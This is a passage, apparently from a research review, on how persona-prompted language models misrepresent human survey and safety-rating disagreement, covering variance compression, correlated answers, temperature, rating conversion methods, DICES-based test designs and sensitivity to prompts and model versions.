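Such personas exaggerate the gap between groups and hide disagreement within them. In the invented example, the panel's total variance falls to 0.09, less than half the true figure, and all of it is between groups. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) suggest that language models give such uniform survey answers because they tend to give the most common response.

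### How much disagreement models lose

Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models the profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries and territories and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The table shows the standard deviation of the answers within each of ten income groups, averaged across the groups.

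| | Standard deviation within income groups | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.86 | 60% |

The bottom five models kept only 16% to 22% of the variance within groups. All six models got the direction of the income effect right and slightly overstated its size. Real people's satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up the income scale, and the models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28.

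Part of the shortfall comes from the task of predicting individual answers. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average answer of everyone who fits the profile, and these averages vary less than individual answers do. Even the best possible forecaster by this measure would therefore produce too little spread. An evaluator who chooses the model that best predicts individuals may be choosing one that understates disagreement.

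The models did better at showing which groups were most divided. Among human respondents, life satisfaction varied most in the poorest group, whose standard deviation was 45% above the human average for all income groups. Claude Sonnet 5's standard deviation for the same group was 58% above its own average. But the models often got the shares of very satisfied and very dissatisfied people wrong, and a review threshold depends on shares like these. Life satisfaction is heavily studied, so the pattern may not hold for ratings of unfamiliar chatbot replies.

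An evaluator who uses personas only to plan a human study, such as a harm survey, can also recruit too few raters if the personas' answers vary too little. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* measured how much warmer partisans felt towards their own party than towards the other one. The standard deviation was 31.4 points among real people and 16.1 among ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's personas. The researchers then calculated how many people a survey would need for an 80% chance of detecting the change in this gap since 2012. They got 129 from the human data and 16 from the simulated data. The simulation had also exaggerated the change, but its smaller spread alone would have cut the number to about 35.

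### Flattened groups and outsiders' views

The same uniformity appears when models write freely. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities and compared their written answers with those of four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran the models in mid-2023 and collected 100 answers per identity to each question. The models' answers varied less than the people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to a question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

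The models' answers about what it is like to be non-binary in the United States often described other people ignoring the speaker's pronouns, as if every non-binary person used "they". One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to imitate its members. When asked about life as a member of the group, the personas of White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision gave answers closer to these imitations than to what members wrote. When asked about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. A model may answer this way because text that names an identity is often written by outsiders.

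On the rating tasks, which included judging whether three messages were toxic, the models' answers showed no such resemblance to outsiders' imitations but were still less varied than people's answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model does best at that task when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Instruction tuning probably contributes, since it made models worse at predicting the most divisive answers in *SimBench*.

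Memorised statistics can also reduce disagreement. Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026) describes Dalloul and Pfeifer's study of three surveys about future inflation. In the human surveys, 44% to 70% of answers were more than three percentage points from the most common one, compared with almost none in samples from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 3 matched the median of about 3% in a 2020 survey, but 95% of its personas' answers fell within a two-point range, while human answers ranged from about −25% to +27%. Detailed personas and instructions not to look up statistics made no difference. Dalloul and Pfeifer think the models were recalling published inflation figures, an explanation that can't apply to ratings of a new chatbot reply.

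A model that follows its personas more closely may lose more of the disagreement within a group. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compares personas described as high or low on a trait. In every model that ranked them almost perfectly, the two sets' average answers were more than six standard deviations apart. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by less than 1%, so almost no "low" persona would answer like a "high" one. But MiniMax-M2-Her barely followed its personas, and its simulated population was still the least like real people.

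### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore disagreement

The simplest proposed remedy is to raise the model's temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The table applies this to an invented model that badly underestimates how many people in each group would object.

| Share who say "unsafe" | Real people | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
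|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| Group B | 35% | 5% | 19% | 32% |
| Group C | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Total | 34.5% | 5% | 16% | 30% |

At a temperature of 4, the total looks fairly accurate, but group C is still 19 points too low. Raising the temperature moves every group towards an even split but can never take a share across 50%. So if the model starts with "safe" as the more likely answer for group C, no temperature will produce a majority who say "unsafe".

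Tests on real models also found practical limits to raising the temperature. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's answers varied more at higher temperatures, but they varied far too little at the standard temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues had to raise GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 before its answers contained as many different words and phrases as people's. At that temperature it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on the three other measures.

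The added variation also doesn't reflect stable differences between personas. Suppose 40 of 100 people object to a reply. If the evaluator shows it to them again, mostly the same 40 will object, and they can explain why. If each of 100 identical personas has a 40% chance of objecting, about 40 will object each time, but which ones object will vary at random, so the evaluator would learn nothing about which users the reply would upset.

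An evaluator can check whether the personas in a group differ from one another by running each persona several times and using the law of total variance to separate variation between personas from variation between runs of the same persona. If nearly all the variation is between runs, the panel behaves like one simulated person answering at random. Some variation between runs is acceptable because real people are sometimes inconsistent too. Asking a few human raters the same question twice would show how much to accept.

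### Turning written reactions into ratings

Market researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs have proposed a remedy that does not change the temperature. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 57 surveys of ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 participants in the United States. When GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated their likelihood of buying a product directly, they usually chose 3 out of 5 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people chose 4 or 5.

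The researchers' alternative, semantic similarity rating, has three steps:

1. The persona-prompted model writes a short reaction to the product.
2. A second model turns the reaction, and five reference statements that stand for the ratings 1 to 5, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. The method measures how similar the reaction is to each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

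For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.39 become 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09 after the subtraction, and 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% after rescaling. Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of reference statements.

The table shows how well each approach matched the human surveys. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of answers, so 1 is a perfect match.

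| Model and method | Distribution similarity | Share of the highest achievable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct ratings | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct ratings | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | 0.80 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity, no persona | 0.91 | 16% |

The paper's headline claim that the method achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability comes from the last column. The researchers split the human respondents into random halves and used the correlation between the halves' average ratings across the 57 products as a ceiling. They divided the model's correlation with one half by this split-half ceiling, after averaging both over 2,000 random splits. GPT-4o's correlation with the human averages was 0.72 before this adjustment. Test–retest reliability normally describes how consistently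 the same people answer a question twice, which these surveys didn't measure because each person answered only once.

The 90% therefore measures how well the model ranks products by average appeal. GPT-4o's direct ratings scored 82% even though nearly every persona gave the same answer, so the score provides no information about disagreement.

The improvement in distribution similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The average human rating was close to 4 for every product, so a single fixed distribution would match most of the surveys well. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the distributions best with no persona at all, when it could barely tell popular products from unpopular ones. (With the best set of reference statements, its score in the last column rose from 16% to 50%, still far below the result with personas.)

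Much of the spread can come from the conversion. If every persona wrote the reaction in the worked example, the results would show that 10% of people chose 2 and 30% chose 5, even though the personas all agreed. The method also has an optional temperature-like setting that widens or narrows this distribution. Maier and colleagues left it at its neutral value, but they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so the match may be worse on other surveys.

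The method still looks useful for ranking. GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating reached 88% of the achievable correlation, compared with only 65% for a conventional machine-learning model that the researchers trained on half the surveys and tested on the other half. An evaluator could test whether written reactions rank chatbot replies by average harm equally well. The evidence is less encouraging for subgroups, because the personas followed real differences by age and income but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity.

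*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, used the same rating technique in a stricter test that compared whole populations. It mapped the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers and placed simulated people, each based on a real reviewer's history, on the same map. The simulations ranked individual products fairly well, but only 4.6% to 9.4% of real reviewers had a simulated one nearby. Within groups, the similarity between personas' preferences was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users, where 1 means the preferences point in exactly the same direction.

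### Asking for the distribution

Asking a model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer avoids having every persona pick the most common one. If the model estimates that 60% of group C would object, the estimate also accounts for the 40% who wouldn't.

Amin and colleagues cite research in which forecasts of this kind were more accurate than role-play. Powdthavee cites research in which models sampled poorly from known statistical distributions, which is another reason to ask for percentages.

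A panel can match the spread of human answers and still get the percentages wrong. If the model estimates that 42% of group C would object when the true share is 60%, its variance is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, almost identical to the true 0.240, but its estimate is 18 points too low. Evaluators therefore need to compare both the shares and the spread with human answers.

### Retraining the model

Researchers can also retrain the model to make its answers vary more. Dalloul and Pfeifer trained a small Llama 3 model to forget published inflation statistics while keeping its general abilities. Before this training, 92% of its simulated answers were identical, and none was more than three points from the most common answer. Afterwards, 43% were more than three points away, close to the 44% of human answers that were.

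The new disagreement did not match the differences between human demographic groups. One version of the retrained model predicted the highest inflation expectations for college-educated people, contrary to the human pattern, and another gave nearly the same average for every demographic group. An evaluator who looked only at the overall spread of answers would have judged both versions a success.

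Training on real people's answers is more promising. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) covers four models and three social surveys, with the demographic group given in the prompt as a persona. Before this training, three of the models collapsed towards a single answer on all three surveys. After training on more than about 3,000 individual answers from real people, every model came within 10% of the correct value on a measure of how often answers match. This is a median across many questions and groups, so some groups could still be far off.

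The kind of training data seems to affect how much disagreement a persona panel keeps within a group. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, models produced a narrower range of simulated people after extra training in playing personas. Survey answers show how often people in the same group disagree, but examples of convincing role-play don't necessarily do so. For a safety evaluation, the survey answers used in training would have to come from human raters.

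## Whether answers to different questions go together as they do in people

In most tests on opinion surveys, simulated people's views on unrelated subjects correlate more strongly than real people's do, and their demographic traits account for too much of what they say. Nobody appears to have run the same test on persona-prompted ratings of chatbot safety, although safety questionnaires often cover several kinds of harm and combine the answers.

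### How a panel can match every question and still be wrong

Suppose 100 people and 100 personas each judge whether a chatbot's reply could cause serious harm and whether it shows unfair bias.

| Answers | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both | 40 | 10 |
| "Yes" to harm only | 10 | 40 |
| "Yes" to bias only | 10 | 40 |
| "No" to both | 40 | 10 |

Half of each panel says "yes" to each question, so the marginal distributions match, and so does the response spread. For two yes-or-no questions, the correlation is

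r = (P_both − P₁P₂) / √(P₁(1 − P₁) × P₂(1 − P₂))

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares who say "yes" to each question. This gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6 for the people and (0.10 − 0.25)/0.25 = −0.6 for the personas. People who see harm in the reply usually see bias too, while personas that see one usually don't see the other.

The error also affects the overall verdict. Under the DICES rule, a rater's verdict is unsafe if they answer "yes" to any question, so 60% of the people and 90% of the personas would call the reply unsafe. An evaluator who checked each question separately would miss the error.

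### Links between group averages

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared how answers to different questions go together in real and simulated responses to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They used ten groups: men, women, two age bands, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. For the persona panel, they prompted Phi-3 Mini, a small model that Microsoft released in 2024, to answer as a member of each group. They compared this panel with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit communities such as AskAGerman. Each set-up answered every question 500 times for each group.

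The comparison had three steps:

1. Calculate each group's average answer to each question. This left out 18 questions whose options have no order.
2. For every pair of questions, correlate the ten group averages on one question with the ten on the other. The remaining 175 questions form 15,225 pairs.
3. Correlate the full list of human correlations with the simulated list, and calculate the typical gap between them (the root-mean-square error).

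The researchers set a floor by shuffling each question's human averages among the groups, which keeps the averages but breaks the links between questions. They set a ceiling by comparing two random halves of the human data. They also repeated the analysis after merging the questions into 12 topics.

| | Match with human pattern, questions | Typical gap, questions | Match with human pattern, topics | Typical gap, topics |
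|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human data | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| One human half against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

A match of 0.158 means that the simulated correlations account for about 2.5% of the variation in the human ones. OpinionGPT came closer to people on single questions for eight of the ten groups but reproduced the pattern of correlations less well. However, its typical gap on questions was slightly smaller, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than the finding that both are far from the ceiling.

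One small model from 2024 can't show how today's models would do. The correlations are also between group averages, so they don't show whether individuals' answers go together. If more people in one group than in another object to slurs, and more also object to political bias, the two averages rise together even if mostly different people object to each. Williams and colleagues could not test this for individuals because the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person completed the whole questionnaire.

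### Simulated people are too consistent

Tests that produce a full set of answers for each persona avoid this limitation. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, on 52 attitude questions.

One of their measures uses the first principal component. If a researcher had to replace each person's 52 answers with one score, this component is the weighted sum that would keep as much as possible of the variation between people. In US opinion data it often resembles a left–right scale. The share of the variation it explains shows how far one dimension can stand in for all the answers. If every pair of k questions had the same positive correlation r, that share would be

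share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 52 questions, the first measure is 12% when r is 0.1 and 31% when r is 0.3. The second measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation table, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when some answer is perfectly predictable from the others.

On these measures, the personas' answers were much more closely linked than people's. Accounting for the traits in the persona prompt weakened the links far more for the models than for people, so the models' links depended too much on demographics. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of variation in the answers and lacked some of the weaker ones. In a safety evaluation, a similar panel might have personas that are stricter or more lenient about everything, but none that are strict about false medical claims and lenient about swearing.

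Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the excess with newer models. In one of their three US surveys, 622 people from an online marketplace answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The personas included age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the table, a value of 1 means the same level as in people.

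| Compared with people | Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Gemma 4 26B (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Two samples of real people differed by no more than 20% on any of these measures. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on all four, but it answered all 14 questions together, while the others answered them separately. Having earlier answers in context may make a model's later answers more consistent with them, so this result doesn't show that stronger models are worse.

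Models' answers are also too closely linked outside politics. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports on 37 models that posed as Lithuanian employees and answered a 68-question survey about work. Psychologists divide such surveys into subscales, sets of questions that each measure one thing, such as energy at work or dedication to it. In the human data, a third of the subscale pairs were so closely linked that they failed a standard test of whether they measure separate things. In the models' answers, two thirds of the pairs failed on average. One proposed explanation is that a model reduces a detailed persona to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answers every question to fit it.

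The personas in that study did not exaggerate demographic differences, though. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved its answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Demographics may dominate a persona's answers mainly when a trait has a strong public stereotype, as political party does in the United States.

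Some evidence about links between traits and answers is more favourable. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models the profiles of people in a 2024 European Union survey on attitudes to AI. Several models mostly put age and education groups in the right order on general attitudes, but they did worse on specific workplace uses of AI. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a first, tentative indication that models link attributes to answers much as people do. A panel could get these links right and still make each persona's opinions too consistent with one another.

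### Why randomness is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature weakens the correlations between answers, but only by adding noise. If r is the correlation between two stable opinions, random variation in the answers reduces it to

r_observed = r × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two questions, meaning the correlation between a person's answers when asked the same thing twice. A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.3 if both reliabilities are 0.5. If the true human figure is 0.3, the panel now matches it, but half of the variation in its answers is noise.

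Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened the excess correlations. With Qwen 3.8, however, the personas' reliability dropped to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When real people retook the survey ten days later, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. When personas answered the same question twice, their answers fell on different sides in 15% to 18% of cases.

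The researchers' own remedy gives each persona lasting traits, including a random level of interest in politics, a set of values, and a list of issues on which it disagrees with its party. Personas with less interest in politics disagree more often. The method then makes each persona's answers more repeatable and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party. When the researchers held reliability at 90% of the human level, this method had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of two models and three surveys. For Qwen 3.8 on the 14-question survey, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed.

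Safety evaluators could try the same idea by making some personas strict about bias but relaxed about political content, and others the reverse. They would need human ratings to decide how common each combination should be. Nobody has tested the method outside US political opinion.

### Whether a question measures the same thing in every group

Links between questions also determine whether an evaluator can compare groups. Suppose two groups find a reply criticizing a politician equally harmful, but only one counts such criticism as "unfair bias". That group will say "yes" more often when asked whether the reply shows unfair bias, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it is more sensitive to harm. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying view are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to.

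The usual test starts from a factor model, which treats each answer as a reflection of an underlying view that nobody can observe directly:

answer = τ + λ × view + error

The loading λ is how strongly the answer varies with the view, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when the view is zero. Researchers fit the model to all groups at once and, at each step, require more of its parameters to be equal across groups.

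| Step | What must be the same in every group | What the researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the view relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the view |
| Residual | Also the error variances | The spread of the raw scores |

If the model fits clearly worse after a step, invariance fails there. A common rule is that the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, should not fall by more than 0.01. An evaluator can say that one group finds a chatbot more harmful than another group does only if scalar invariance holds.

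Simulated answers can fail before these comparisons begin, because the factor model may not fit them. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), a four-factor model had a fit index of only 0.827 on the simulated answers, and researchers usually look for at least 0.90. Testing for invariance also requires a lot of data. *Plausible but Not Valid* left invariance out of its scores because the factor models did not run reliably on samples of the size it used.

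Differential item functioning is the same problem in a single question. A standard way to look for it has four steps:

1. Give each respondent a total score from all the questions, as a rough measure of the underlying view.
2. For each question, fit the regression log[P(yes)/P(no)] = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group.
3. Examine c and d. If c is not zero, one group says "yes" more readily than another at the same score. If d is not zero, the size of that difference depends on the score.
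4. Remove the questions that fail from the total score and repeat, since they may have distorted it.

For a persona panel, the two groups can be real raters and simulated raters with the same traits. The test only finds questions where the gap between the groups differs from the gap on the other questions. If a model answers "yes" too often on every question, matching raters on total score hides the error, so the evaluator must also compare the groups' total scores.

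Human raters' answers don't necessarily fit together as expected either. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examined how groups used a harm scale from 0 to 4 when judging AI-generated images. When East Asian raters gave an image a 3 rather than a 1, trained experts were not consistently more likely to call it unsafe. The East Asian raters still separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. A difference between two groups' average ratings may therefore partly reflect how they use the scale, and a persona panel that reproduced the difference would also be reproducing that scale use.

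### What goes wrong in a safety questionnaire

The overall verdict depends on whether the same raters say "yes" to several questions, because one "yes" is enough for a rater to count as calling the conversation unsafe. Suppose 5% of a panel says "yes" to each of the 16 questions in DICES-350. If the same people say "yes" every time, 5% of the panel calls the conversation unsafe. If the answers are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. A simulated panel will therefore give too few unsafe verdicts if its answers are more strongly correlated than people's, and too many if they are less so, even if it matches the human rate of "yes" on every question.

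Exaggerated answers to one question can also distort a group's overall verdict. Suppose 20% of a group sees unfair bias in a reply, 15% sees some other problem, and the two are unrelated. Then 32% of the group sees at least one problem and calls the reply unsafe (1 − 0.80 × 0.85). If a stereotype raises the share of personas that report bias to 35%, the overall figure rises to 45%, even though the answers about other problems are correct.

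Persona panels may also lack members who are strict about everything. In the DICES regressions by Homan and colleagues, separate baselines for each rater and conversation explained most of the variation, while demographic traits added almost nothing. Two personas with identical traits have no lasting difference in strictness. If each persona had a 20% chance of objecting to any reply, independently of its other answers, fewer than one in 10,000 would object to at least eight replies out of ten, while a real panel could easily include several people who do.

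A persona panel's answers may therefore follow demographic traits too closely, but show too little of the consistency that comes from each real rater's tendency to be strict or lenient across questions.

### The closest test on harm ratings

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested how nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, use a questionnaire about hate speech when they are not given personas. The questionnaire has ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and 11,143 people had used it to rate about 50,000 comments.

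The analysis uses a formula that *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) had applied to the human ratings:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder answer. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a "yes" to the question, α is the rater's threshold, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. The formula separates how hateful a comment is from how readily the rater objects.

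All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of question and model, which should be zero if the model differs from people by the same amount on every question. Thirty of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. Given their overall thresholds, all the models said "yes" too readily when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, and they were generally too reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

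An evaluator would therefore reach different conclusions about the same model from different questions. The errors also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as too hateful, and most rated comments about gay people as not hateful enough. Yet a hatefulness score built from the models' answers alone ranked the comments almost as the human score did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

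### How DICES could fill the gap

No published study appears to have tested whether persona-prompted safety ratings have the right links between questions. *SimBench* splits DICES-990 into 27,748 separate questions and scores each one individually. DICES-350 is better suited to the task because every rater judged every conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues released each rater's answers. A test could work like this:

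1. Write a persona for each rater from their race, gender and age, and have the model answer all 16 questions about every conversation. This takes 36,400 runs. For some conversations, ask the questions separately to see whether answering them together makes the personas more consistent.
2. Combine the answers into the five categories of harm, since a "yes" to some individual questions may be too rare to give stable correlations. Subtract each conversation's average, or the worst conversations will make every category look related.
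3. Correlate the ten pairs of categories, and compare the results with the human ones. For the floor, shuffle each category's human answers among the raters within each conversation. For the ceiling, compare random halves of the human panel.
4. Calculate each rater's share of "yes" answers in each category, and check whether the strict human raters have simulated counterparts.
5. Apply the one-"yes" rule, and compare the overall verdicts.
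6. Test each category for differential item functioning between real and simulated raters, first overall and then within each racial group.

The fourth step would probably be the hardest to pass. Five racial groups, two genders and three age bands allow at most 30 different personas for 104 people, which means many raters would share a prompt. In the last step, the margins of error should come from resampling raters, not individual ratings, because the thousands of ratings from Black raters came from only 23 people.

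Because DICES is public, a good result would need to be confirmed on unpublished conversations, with each human rater answering every question about every conversation. If different people rated different categories, researchers could measure how common each objection is but not whether the same people raise them.

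## Whether results survive a change of prompt, model or date

Most tests of persona panels use one prompt wording, one version of each model and one date. The next safety evaluation will probably use different ones, so an evaluator needs to know how much the results depend on them. Survey researchers distinguish reliability, which is how closely a method's results agree across repeated uses, from validity, which is how closely they match the truth.

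### Panels that reproduce themselves

In 2026, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested both qualities with a survey about plant-based meat alternatives, and reported the results in *Consistently Wrong* on their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). They ran the survey in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study has 11,648 observations and covers 123 survey variables.

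| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| The model writes a batch of respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| The model adds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| The model first writes a diverse set of personas, then expands it | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The last synthetic method was almost exactly as repeatable as a survey of people. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved consistency much more than agreement. Demographics and broad preferences were the most stable from week to week, while product perceptions and the links between answers were less stable. A harm rating is probably more like a product perception than a broad preference.

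### What the margin of error leaves out

A margin of error based on the number of personas covers only the chance variation in one model's answers to one prompt. In the invented example, 10,000 simulated answers from a single model and wording gave group C an "unsafe" rate of 42%, give or take 1 point. If other sensible wordings gave results with a standard deviation of 4 points, an interval that included this variation would run from about 34% to 50%.

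The wider interval still misses the true rate of 60%, because trying other wordings can't reveal an error that they all share.

### The same facts in a different order

Evaluators might not think to record the order in which a prompt lists a persona's details. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested the effect of that order in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) the demographic and ideological details of 200 survey respondents and asked it 30 policy questions. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the order of the details. The table shows the simulated support for four of the policies.

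| Policy | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 21% | 31% | 41% |
| Decrease police spending | 36% | 45% | 52% |
| Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Increase border patrols | 32% | 35% | 38% |

The lowest and highest results differed by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. On police spending and the trade agreement, whether the majority was in favour or against depended on the order.

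These are the extremes of 100 runs. Judging by the standard deviations, two orders chosen at random would typically differ by only 2 or 3 points. The study is an unfinished draft and reports no repeated runs with a fixed order, so some of the variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. The extremes matter most when an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the one with the most favorable result.

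The draft also breaks down GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors by group. The average error was 10 points for all respondents, 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 points for White Republicans. White Republicans are a much larger group, so the small number of Black Republicans doesn't fully explain the model's errors about them. The model badly misjudged the size of support in both groups, but it identified the majority's side on 83% of questions for White Republicans and only half for Black Republicans.

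### How the prompt assigns an identity

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts from 47 earlier papers by how they introduce the persona and how they convey its identity. The prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present an interview in which the persona has already stated its identity. They convey that identity through a plain description, labelled categories such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". The researchers tested all nine combinations on five open models.

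The self-descriptions that models wrote for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to be the most alike and to rely most on words that marked the persona as a member of its group. Names and the interview format both reduced the use of such words. When the prompt asked OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) to think of a Hispanic person, 99% of the self-descriptions were not in English. When the prompt used the interview format with the same plain description of the identity, all were in English.

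The gains were smaller on 100 opinion questions from Pew. Lutz and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between simulated and human answers, on which random answers scored 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B (2024), scored 0.12 when an interview stated the identity outright and 0.14 with the other formats. For White men, an interview with labelled categories cut the distance from 0.17 to 0.14. Names did not bring this model's answers closer to human opinions, though the paper recommends them partly to improve alignment.

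The choice of model had a much larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, 2024) and Gemma 3 27B (Google, 2025) both did worse than random answering. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. Llama was good at predicting the majority's answer, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the problem.

OLMo 2 7B came closest to Black people's opinions and was furthest from White people's. Occhipinti and colleagues found the reverse racial order for ratings of offensiveness. A model or prompt that represents a group's opinions well in polls therefore may not represent that group's judgments of harm.

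### Changing several settings at once

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated the GPT-3 study in which the model predicted a person's missing survey answer from their other answers. In the original study, the associations between answers in the simulated data correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt style and amount of personal information, using 500 of the original survey's respondents. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers. A few of these had very few complete respondents, but the range was 0.23 to 0.78 across those with at least 100.

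A second test covered 252 combinations of choices and two psychological scales, one on racial preferences and one on the belief that people get what they deserve. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 in people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With one combination, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a correlation of 0.24, close to the human figure. Raising the temperature alone from 1 to 1.5 lowered the correlation to −0.18.

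The human benchmark came from only 85 people, and two random halves of them disagreed with each other about as much as a simulation disagreed with one half. The test is therefore weak evidence about which set-ups are accurate. It is better evidence that the choice of set-up can determine the conclusion. It also suggests that the model's random sampling isn't the only cause of the variation, because results varied just as widely among set-ups with the temperature at zero. Set-ups that did well on one measure, such as ranking people, often did poorly on another.

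### Changing the model or its version

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and that studies of synthetic respondents usually report one version per model. The meat-alternatives survey ran for three weeks, which is too short to show how much such changes affect results over a year.

A newer version can also be worse. In the tests by Shor and colleagues, the average error for the whole population rose from 8.2 points with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) to 9.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025). Among Democrats, the median error rose from 11.8 points to 20.0. An evaluator who rechecked only the whole-population error after upgrading would have missed the much larger increase among Democrats.

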